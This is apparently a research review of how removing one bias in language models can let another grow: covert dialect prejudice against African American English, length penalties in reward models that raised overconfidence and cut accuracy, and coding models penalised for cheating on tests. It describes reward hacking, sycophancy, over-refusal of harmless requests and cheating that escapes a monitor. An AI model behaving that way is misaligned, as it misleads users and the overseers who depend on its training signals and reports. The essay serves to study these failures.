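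*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) distinguished overt from covert stereotypes. Overt stereotypes are the traits a model associates with Black people when a prompt names their race. Covert stereotypes are the traits it associates with people who write in African American English (AAE) when the prompt does not mention race.

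### Matched-guise testing

Sociolinguists use the matched-guise technique to measure attitudes toward languages and dialects. Listeners hear recordings in two varieties and rate the speakers' character. If the content is the same, a difference in ratings suggests prejudice about the variety.

Hofmann and colleagues adapted this technique to text. They used 2,019 tweets in AAE and a translation of each into Standardized American English (SAE). One tweet ends "they be feelin too real", for example, and its translation ends "they feel too real". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model considered various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective x is

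q(x) = average of log [P(x | AAE version) / P(x | SAE version)]

A score of 0 means dialect makes no difference on average, and a score of 0.1 means the adjective is about 10% more likely after AAE.

The researchers also compared 2,000 AAE tweets with 2,000 unrelated SAE tweets. This comparison is less controlled but more realistic, because two job applicants rarely write the same thing in different dialects.

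### Adjectives, jobs and court decisions

The study tested 12 versions of GPT2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT3.5 and GPT4. The newest was a 2023 version of GPT4, so the results come from an earlier generation of models.

The adjectives came from studies, published between 1933 and 2012, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' covert stereotypes were closest to the human stereotypes of 1933, and were even more negative. Their overt stereotypes were closest to those of 2012. For GPT3.5 and GPT4, the only two models in the study trained with human feedback, the five strongest overt associations were all positive and the five strongest covert associations were all negative.

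Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match writers with 84 occupations. The models associated AAE less with occupations in general, and least with jobs that require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The jobs they associated with it most included cook, soldier and guard. Across the models overall, occupations more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige. But this relationship was weak and not statistically significant for GPT3.5, partly because that model strongly associated AAE with music and entertainment.

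In a third experiment, the models judged imaginary defendants, with a tweet as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used SAE. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7% of AAE users and 22.8% of SAE users to death. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the study's preprint, gives results for each model. GPT4 convicted 49.8% of AAE users and 35.3% of SAE users, and sentenced 10.5% and 6.2% to death. A few of the smaller models showed no difference or favored AAE users. The tweets contain no information about the crime, so the design isolates the effect of dialect, although no court would decide a case this way.

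### What model size and human feedback changed

Larger models processed AAE better and had weaker overt stereotypes, but their covert stereotypes were stronger. The largest size group contained only GPT3.5, which was also trained with human feedback, so its results cannot separate the effects of size and feedback.

To study feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT3.5 with its predecessor GPT3, which had not received it. These were the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with Black people or with AAE:

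| Cue in the prompt | GPT3, no human feedback | GPT3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Race | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

According to the preprint, the average rating of the overt adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rating of the covert adjectives went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

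The researchers also measured stereotype strength, the average score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the other adjectives. Covert strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but this too could be chance. Hofmann and colleagues correctly concluded that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, but the gap widened because the overt stereotypes improved. This comparison gives little support to their further claim that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice. It used only nine prompts, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in either direction.

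### Whether dialect prompts measure race

The dialect prompts never mention race, so the results might reflect a prejudice against dialects in general, or against any text that departs from standard English. The preprint describes tests of both explanations on GPT2, RoBERTa and T5.

The first test used the same stories in several dialects. Stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. The Indian English figure was not significantly different from zero. This suggests that AAE evokes the stereotypes more than other dialects, although in RoBERTa alone Indian English came close to AAE (0.046 against 0.053).

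In the second test, the researchers randomly altered about a quarter of the words in the SAE tweets. The noisy text was much harder for the models to process than AAE, but it evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly (0.048 against 0.097). An invented error, "he am going", had no significant effect. Real features of AAE, such as "she be drinking" for "she's usually drinking", did have a significant effect, and sentences with more of them evoked stronger stereotypes. The researchers attributed the effect of the noise to changes that happened to resemble AAE, such as dropped words. Even so, some of the measured prejudice may be a response to non-standard text in general.

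Informality could also matter, because translating a tweet into SAE may make it sound more formal. The comparison of unrelated tweets partly controls for this, since people wrote both sets for Twitter. In that comparison, the difference in conviction rates shrank from 8.5 to 2.7 percentage points, but the difference in death sentences grew from 3.0 to 8.5. Informality therefore can't easily explain all the results, though the tweets also differed in topic.

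Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate race from social prestige. They tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on AAE, SAE and two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Pidgin has low prestige, while Nigerian Standard English is the variety used in schools and institutions. The prompts asked the models to describe a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

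On average, the models associated negative adjectives more with AAE and Nigerian Pidgin than with SAE, but less with Nigerian Standard English than with SAE. The leading adjectives included "shady" and "unstable" for AAE, and "corrupt" and "foreign" for Pidgin. Race alone cannot explain this pattern, because speakers of both Nigerian varieties are mostly Black. But Nigerian Standard English looks much like SAE in writing, so the models may not have recognised the writers as Nigerian. A language model wrote the Nigerian texts, although two native speakers checked them.

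The effects were small, only modestly larger than those of trivial changes such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". AAE and Pidgin were also the hardest for the models to process, which is another possible explanation for the penalty. For Pidgin, the probabilities of both "loud" and "quiet" rose by similar amounts, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The noise experiment by Hofmann and colleagues is evidence against this explanation for AAE, but they ran it only on older models.

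Dialect prompts therefore measure a mixture of responses to race, prestige and unfamiliar text. This matters for explaining the prejudice but less for its consequences, because a hiring system that penalises AAE disadvantages many Black applicants whatever the reason.

### Replications on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 personal introductions, each written in both AAE and SAE. On average, they judged the writer hireable 31 percentage points less often when the introduction was in AAE. All 19 models judged AAE writers hireable less often, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Sixteen models also judged AAE writers less intelligent, with an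 average gap of 18 points across all 19.

The largest gap, 77 points, was on whether the tone was professional. This is weaker evidence of prejudice against the writer than a gap on hireability or intelligence. Those are judgements about the person, whereas a model judging tone may be applying a convention about workplace writing.

Törnberg also changed only the name in 211 short biographies. All 19 models favoured Black names over white ones for hiring, by an average of 3 points, but 18 of them rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and perhaps overcorrected, the bias that auditors are most likely to check, discrimination by name in hiring. An audit that used only names and hiring decisions would miss the penalty for dialect.

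Comparing candidates directly, as employers often do, can make the bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 to rate pairs of AAE and SAE tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the AAE versions less favourably even when they saw each tweet separately. When DeepSeek-V3 saw both versions together, the standardised difference between the two versions' ratings grew by an average of 52%. The increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama, Meta's family of models.

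Telling the models which dialect each tweet used did not reliably reduce the bias, and in side-by-side comparisons it widened the gap for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues saw this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who had found more positive stereotypes when they made race explicit. But the label named a dialect rather than a race, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

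### Biased associations in models that pass explicit tests

Researchers can also look for hidden stereotypes without using dialect. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024 preprint; published in PNAS in 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. The test infers stereotypes from how people pair words instead of asking for their opinions. GPT-4 appeared unbiased on three standard benchmarks but showed bias on the new test.

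A word association does no harm by itself, so it matters whether it predicts decisions. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the work as showing that the word association test does predict models' decisions. A model that passes a test for explicit bias may therefore still treat groups unequally.

### "Aligned but Blind"

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism for this discrepancy. Their team, which included Hofmann and Bai, compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with its aligned version, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and safe. The two share the same initial training, so this is a direct before-and-after comparison.

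The explicit prompts tested how far the model agreed that "black" was related to negative words, guilt or weapons. In the implicit prompts, the model had to pair "black" and "white" with such words or their opposites. An unbiased model would agree with almost none of the explicit statements and pair "black" with the negative words about half the time.

| Test | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
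| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment greatly reduced explicit bias but increased implicit bias. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model's implicit bias fell to 38.5%. When they indicated that the words meant colours, its implicit bias was 93.6%, almost the same as with the ambiguous words. Sun and colleagues concluded that the aligned model read the ambiguous words as colours, so they did not trigger its safeguards against racial bias.

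To test this, they examined the internal activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. They recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts, then inserted them into another prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Their race-blind score was

change in P(colour) − change in P(race)

averaged over the model's layers. A positive score means that the activations pushed the answer more towards colour. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ambiguous words and −0.345 on names, so it could still represent race when the context was clear. The base model scored close to zero on both.

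Sun and colleagues then tried to make the aligned 8B model more aware of race. They took its activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them in the implicit prompts. The substitution reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2% and worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial terms reduced it further, to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the early layers worked equally well and also reduced explicit bias, from 61.1% to 11.5%.

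The activation experiment gives less ambiguous evidence for the mechanism than the fine-tuning experiment, because some of the fine-tuning examples discussed racial discrimination and could have taught the model to be cautious as well as to recognise race. Neither experiment observed a safeguard directly. The 8B model also had an explicit bias of 61.1% before the intervention, so it was a poor example of a model that passes explicit tests. The same mechanism may not explain the 70B model's results.

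If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour in the implicit test, pairing it with negative words may reflect colour symbolism rather than a belief about Black people. Sun and colleagues count any association that someone could plausibly interpret as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging a model's output, but it makes the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% weaker evidence that alignment increased racial prejudice.

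### Moved or uncovered

A model that avoids racist statements could still penalise African American English (AAE) for either of two reasons. Training may have penalised overt prejudice while still rewarding prejudiced judgements, so that the model came to rely more on dialect, which would be feature substitution. Alternatively, the model may have learned to penalise AAE from its original training text, and later training removed only the overt stereotypes. In that case, tests that use dialect would reveal a bias that existed before the later training.

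As with Amazon's recruitment tool, only a comparison with the earlier model can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the finished model recommends AAE writers for a job 30 percentage points less often than SAE writers. If the gap was 10 points before safety training, the training made the bias worse. If it was 30, the training did not change it, and if it was 50, the training reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

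The evidence suggests that dialect bias was present before human-feedback training. GPT2, RoBERTa and T5 had covert stereotypes without any human feedback, and the covert stereotypes of GPT3 and GPT3.5 did not differ significantly from each other. Abdullah and Orji tested ten models, including both base and instruction-tuned versions, and all ten associated AAE with more negative adjectives than SAE in the roommate prompts. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE equally. Feedback could therefore leave the prejudice in place without rewarding it, and none of these studies shows that feedback rewarded harsher judgements of AAE.

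This conclusion is tentative because GPT3.5 was a later model, and OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback. Sun and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison and did find an increase after alignment, but they tested the words "black" and "white" instead of dialect. They also attribute the increase to the model becoming less likely to recognise when its existing safeguards should apply, rather than to substitution. Giving the same dialect prompts to a base model and its aligned version would be a more direct test.

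Where feedback leaves dialect prejudice in place, developers could try to train against it directly. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the same trait ratings it had originally given the SAE version. This reduced the gap between the dialects for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately. When the model compared the two versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits but grew for eight. The target ratings came from tweets the model had seen one at a time, which may be why the improvement did not carry over to direct comparisons. Instructing the model to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording of the prompt.

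## Reward models: a length penalty that produced overconfident answers

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, tend to overrate long answers, so the language model learns to write more than a question needs. Many developers respond by penalising length. Here the banned feature is length, and the target property is reward hacking, which means scoring well without giving better answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that a length penalty shortened a model's answers but also made the model more confident and less often correct.

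### Why reward models favour long answers

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person or an AI system preferred. A common method, according to Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

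Pr(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Any feature that is more common among preferred answers therefore tends to raise the score, even if people preferred those answers for another reason.

Preferred answers are slightly longer on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate by Findeis and colleagues (2025) that choosing the longer answer reproduces about 57% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, two collections of human preferences. Reinforcement learning can turn this slight skew into a large one, because the policy can keep adding words as long as they raise the score.

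Preferring longer answers is partly reasonable, since they may contain more useful information. Correcting for length can therefore remove a real sign of quality. Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

### Three ways to correct for length

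The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × n(y) / 100

Here r(x, y) is the original reward for answer y to prompt x, n(y) is the number of tokens in the answer, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 100-token answer loses 8. The developer chooses λ, so the penalty may be weaker or stronger than the bias it is meant to cancel.

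Another approach estimates how much length contributes to the reward and subtracts that amount. The developer measures several features of each answer, such as length and confidence, on a fixed set of examples. A linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the reward:

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ r]

Here Φ is the list of feature values and E is the average over the examples. The corrected reward, which Lamparth and colleagues call a projection, is

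r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

where φᵢ is the length of the answer and gᵢ is its estimated weight. If each extra 100 tokens adds 2 points to the reward when the other features stay the same, a 300-token answer loses 6 points. Repeating the regression on the same examples then gives length a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

Two published methods use variations on this idea. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of reward against length and subtract it from the reward. Fein and colleagues (2026) find a direction in the reward model's activations that distinguishes long from short answers to the same prompt, then remove it, much as earlier researchers removed a gender direction from word vectors.

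ODIN, a method by Chen and colleagues (2024), gives the reward model two outputs. One is trained to correlate with length, and the other, which is meant to measure quality, is trained not to. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this almost eliminated the correlation between length and the quality score while largely preserving the reward model's accuracy. Policies trained with ODIN also outscored ordinary ones at the same answer length.

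Later comparisons were less favourable to ODIN. Bu and colleagues found that an ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31%, although its answers were shorter, at 206 tokens against 261. Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that ODIN did worse than an uncorrected reward model, but their ODIN policy performed worse than the model it started from, so the training may have failed. Bu and colleagues got better results when they kept the length output and let its weight vary with the prompt. This policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens.

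### Corrections across prompts and within them

A correction can remove a reward model's overall correlation with length without removing the preference for length that matters during training. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the curve-fitting and activation methods on five reward models using best-of-N selection. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. This exploits the same weaknesses in a reward model as reinforcement learning does, but doesn't change the model that writes the answers.

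On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, curve fitting reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different prompts were pooled. Selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among these the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three reward models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones.

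A likely reason is that some prompts both call for longer answers and receive higher scores. Length and reward then correlate across prompts even if the reward model gives similar scores to long and short answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the pooled length effect therefore penalises longer answers to the same prompt too heavily.

Curve fitting made the selected answers worse for two reward models, better for two and no different for one, by a measure of quality that adjusts for length. The changes were at most 1.8 percentage points from an even split. With one reward model, however, curve fitting lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 3.6 points. The activation method improved the selected AlpacaEval answers for four reward models and made them worse for the fifth. Some of the researchers who ran this comparison had also developed the activation method. The researchers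 did not measure confidence or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the failures could come from overcorrecting length or from substitution.

### The penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues tested the direct penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt (four here) and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Each run lasted 600 steps, with a KL coefficient β of 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per answer. They tested penalty strengths λ of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

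They tested the trained models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that each model answered in its own words. For each question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was correct. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to check general ability.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
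| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers grouped by stated confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

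With the strongest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than without a penalty. The model was slightly more confident but much less accurate on TriviaQA, and its confidence became a worse predictor of which answers were correct. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43. About four-fifths of that increase came from lower accuracy, and the rest from higher confidence.

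The size of this harm is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29% to 52%, because four runs give only a rough estimate. At λ = 4, accuracy and confidence moved in the same directions as at λ = 8, but Lamparth and colleagues considered those changes too close to the threshold of statistical significance to be conclusive.

The runs with λ = 0 tested whether reinforcement learning would have made the model overconfident without the penalty. Hosking and colleagues (2024) had reported preliminary evidence that it makes answers more assertive. These runs used the same prompts, reward model and number of steps as the penalised runs, but the model's confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed close to their starting values. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

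A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success, because answers became shorter and multiple-choice accuracy did not fall.

### Whether confidence was a substitute

The penalty could have increased confidence in two ways. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, the policy can make up for a lower score on length by sounding more certain, which would be feature substitution. Phrases that express doubt also make an answer longer, so the penalty would discourage them as a direct side effect, even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's score.

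Other research makes substitution plausible. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with higher stated confidence. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. The length penalty could therefore discourage hedges while the reward model gives higher scores to the more confident wording that remains.

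Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how strongly the Skywork model rewarded confidence in the trained policies' answers. They also did not check whether penalised models refused more questions, which could lower measured accuracy, though they thought this unlikely. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so a different combination might produce a different substitute or none.

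The Skywork model had other weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers to change one attribute without changing the length, then compared the reward model's scores with the judgements of a stronger language model. The reward model favoured 10 of the 17 tested attributes that the judge rated worse, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues did not test confidence, and a policy does not necessarily learn to exploit every such preference.

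The likely substitute also seems to vary between systems. Miao and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of length penalty on three other models with a different reward model. Judged quality still declined late in training, but they identified the remaining problem as excessive refusal. They illustrated this with examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy, so their evidence that the penalty caused the refusals is weaker.

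### An illustration with two features

A second bias can grow even if its weight in the reward never changes. The example below uses invented numbers and a simplified setting in which Lamparth and colleagues derived exact results.

With the usual KL penalty, the best policy makes each answer more or less probable according to its reward:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose that the features of its answers are normally distributed and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training then shifts the features' averages by

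Σc / β

where c is the list of reward weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If β is 1, the average of each feature shifts by its covariance with the reward.

Let length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 in the starting policy, so that longer answers tend to be less confident. The reward gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5. The averages shift by

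- length: 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75
- confidence: (−0.5) × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0

The reward favours confidence, but it also favours length, which pushes the policy towards long, hesitant answers. These two effects cancel exactly, so the policy does not become more confident.

A developer now removes the bias towards length by setting its weight to 0:

- length: (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25
- confidence: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

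Confidence rises by 0.5 although its weight has not changed. Similarly, in the simplified image classifier, a misleading object did more harm once the background no longer offset it.

The result depends on how the two features correlate:

| Correlation | Confidence shift before correction | Confidence shift after correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If confidence correlates positively with length, rewarding length also makes answers more confident, so removing the length bias reduces confidence. A length correction can therefore weaken a bias that correlates positively with length while strengthening one that correlates negatively.

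A penalty that is too strong makes the problem worse. If the penalty changes the weight on length from 1 to −1, and the correlation is −0.5, the policy's average length falls by 1.25 and its confidence rises by 1. In the GRPO experiment, the strongest penalty also shortened answers from their original 192 tokens to 170, so it more than cancelled the reward model's bias toward long answers.

The correction also depends on which features the regression includes. If the developer estimates the effect of length without including confidence, the regression gives length a weight of 0.75 instead of 1, because longer answers lose some reward by being less confident. Subtracting 0.75 leaves length with a weight of 0.25. Training then doesn't change average length, so the correction looks perfect, but confidence still rises by 0.375.

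The illustration resembles the GRPO results in that answers became shorter and confidence rose with a penalty, while answers became slightly longer and confidence barely changed without one. Lamparth and colleagues did not report the correlation between length and confidence in Llama's answers, but they cite evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2025) that language models can write longer answers when they are uncertain. The same arithmetic could also explain a loss of accuracy if longer answers were more accurate in the starting policy.

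### Length and sycophancy in eight language models

Sycophancy is another possible substitute if shorter answers tend to be more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this relationship in answers that Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected from language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The analysis used only posts where Reddit users judged the poster to be at fault, so an answer that endorsed the poster's behaviour was probably sycophantic.

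The sample contained 14,375 answers from eight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. A language model labelled whether each answer endorsed the post's author. After allowing for differences between models and posts, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from 108.9 to 140.0. They were shorter on average in six of the eight models.

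The models had also given a simple verdict on each post in response to a separate prompt. Verdicts in the author's favour had no reliable relationship with the length of the longer answer. The difference was 15 characters, with a confidence interval that included zero. The verdict and the endorsement label agreed in only 72.1% of cases. The endorsement label is more relevant here because it describes the text whose length the researchers measured.

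The two-feature illustration suggests that a reward that penalises length could make such answers more sycophantic. But these measurements are observational, and a length penalty might also teach a model to criticise people more briefly. The GRPO experiment found no clear effect on a different form of sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user questions it. The model abandoned 58% of its initially correct answers with λ = 0, 65% with λ = 4 and 60% with λ = 8. The rate was already 65% before training, which left less room for an increase. Agreeing that someone behaved well also differs from abandoning a correct answer, so the experiment did not directly test what the Reddit data suggest.

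The relationship can also run in the opposite direction. Beigi and colleagues (2026), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that training a policy to exploit a preference for either verbosity or sycophancy made it both more verbose and more sycophantic. In that setting, reducing the reward for length might also reduce sycophancy. Developers would need to measure the relationship in their own policy's answers to know which outcome to expect.

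### Correcting several biases together

On UrbanCars, image classifiers relied much less on both the background and the object when developers corrected for both. Several methods for reward models likewise try to correct more than one bias. Some change the training data so that irrelevant features are less predictive of which answer people prefer, while others edit an existing reward model.

RRM, by Tianqi Liu and colleagues (2025), adds training pairs that mix answers from different prompts, so a reward model can no longer do well by relying on features unrelated to the prompt. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a policy trained with RRM's reward had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for one trained with an ordinary reward, and its answers were shorter. However, the reward model's accuracy on a set of reasoning examples fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

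CROME, by Srivastava and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to identify what should make an answer better, then creates training examples that vary these qualities or irrelevant ones. It raised the win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%, again with slightly shorter answers. In a separate best-of-N test, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The increase is small, but worth tracking because Miao and colleagues found refusals after a length penalty.

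Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, presented a method that avoids retraining the reward model. BiasReducer edits only the last layer, which calculates the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. The method has three steps:

1. Train an encoder to detect each attribute from natural differences between answers and from rewrites that deliberately change the attribute.
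2. Calculate an edit for each attribute, and choose its strength so that the reward model's accuracy on ordinary preference data doesn't fall too far.
3. For a new dataset, rank the attributes by how strongly they vary with the reward and how much their edits would change the scores, then apply one or more of the highest-ranked edits.

The edit for an attribute is

w′ = w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

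where w contains the last layer's weights, C is the covariance between the internal representation and the attribute, and λ is now the strength of the edit.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks made up of pairs of answers in which superficial features can mislead. With several edits combined, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Further training with a version of RRM raised accuracy less, by an average of 4 to 5 percentage points on each benchmark, although it did better than the edits for two of the five reward models on JudgeBiasBench. On Arena-StyleConflict, the edits only raised accuracy from well below chance, which is 50%, to about chance.

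They then trained two policies with GRPO, one using the original version of a reward model and the other using the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Reward | Quality | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
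| Qwen3-4B | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Policies trained on the edited reward wrote shorter and less sycophantic answers than those trained on the original, with similar or better quality. This is stronger evidence than benchmark accuracy because it comes from the policies' own answers. It also shows that answers can be shortened without becoming more sycophantic, at least when the method can correct for both length and sycophancy. But none of these measures would directly reveal the overconfidence seen in the length-penalty experiment, where a check on general ability also showed no loss.

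The two-feature illustration shows how BiasReducer's formula could miss a bias. Suppose the internal representation consists only of length and confidence, with a correlation of −0.5 and reward weights of 1 and 0.5. Confidence has no covariance with the original reward, so the method would rank it below length, and editing for confidence would change nothing. A full-strength edit for length would change the weights to 0.4 for length and 0.8 for confidence. Training would then leave average length unchanged but increase confidence by 0.6.

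In this illustration, adding a confidence edit would help only if the method recalculated that edit after editing length. Real reward models use far larger representations, so the same may not hold in practice. A developer could check by training a policy on the edited reward and measuring confidence again in its answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 earlier studies of reward corrections and found none that measured confidence this way.

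Ng and colleagues tried to avoid needing a list of biases. Their theory treats an answer as the product of hidden factors, some reflecting real preferences and others irrelevant. If developers can measure an irrelevant attribute such as length, the method learns a representation that contains only factors independent of it, then trains the reward model on that representation. If they cannot name the attribute, the theory calls for comparing several annotators and keeping only the factors that influence all of them.

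Comparing annotators would filter out one annotator's fondness for lists if another did not share it, but an irrelevant preference common to all of them would look like part of real quality. This is a serious limitation for length and confidence because annotators often choose longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues also cite evidence that annotators are biased against expressions of uncertainty and less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text.

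## Coding models penalised for cheating on their tests

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. A model can also earn the reward by interfering with the tests, so developers can penalise answers that a monitor flags. The target property is cheating, and the possible substitutes are forms of cheating that the monitor misses.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

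The worry that a penalty will redirect bad behaviour instead of ending it predates today's coding models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, called the problem the "nearest unblocked strategy", and the Arbital page of that name explains it. Suppose an AI system searches for the plan that best achieves its goal and finds X, which its programmers dislike, so they add a penalty that covers X. The best remaining plan may then be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty, because whatever made X effective probably makes similar plans effective too.

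In the article's hypothetical example, a system whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, then every other drug on the list of prohibited substances, and the system starts looking for a new drug. When they penalise giving people drugs by force, it considers paying humans to do it, and later an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each penalty seems to work until the system becomes able to consider more plans.

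The argument assumes that the system chooses plans by their results, that there are too many possible plans for anyone to list every plan close to X, and that the programmers can't specify exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square leaves no near-equivalent, because anyone can check the other eight squares, but software offers far more alternatives.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko was an early example in the 1980s, when it helped design fleets for a naval wargame. It found a tactic that the rules allowed but the organisers disliked, in which damaged warships swapped places with fuel ships at the rear. The organisers changed the rules, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed.

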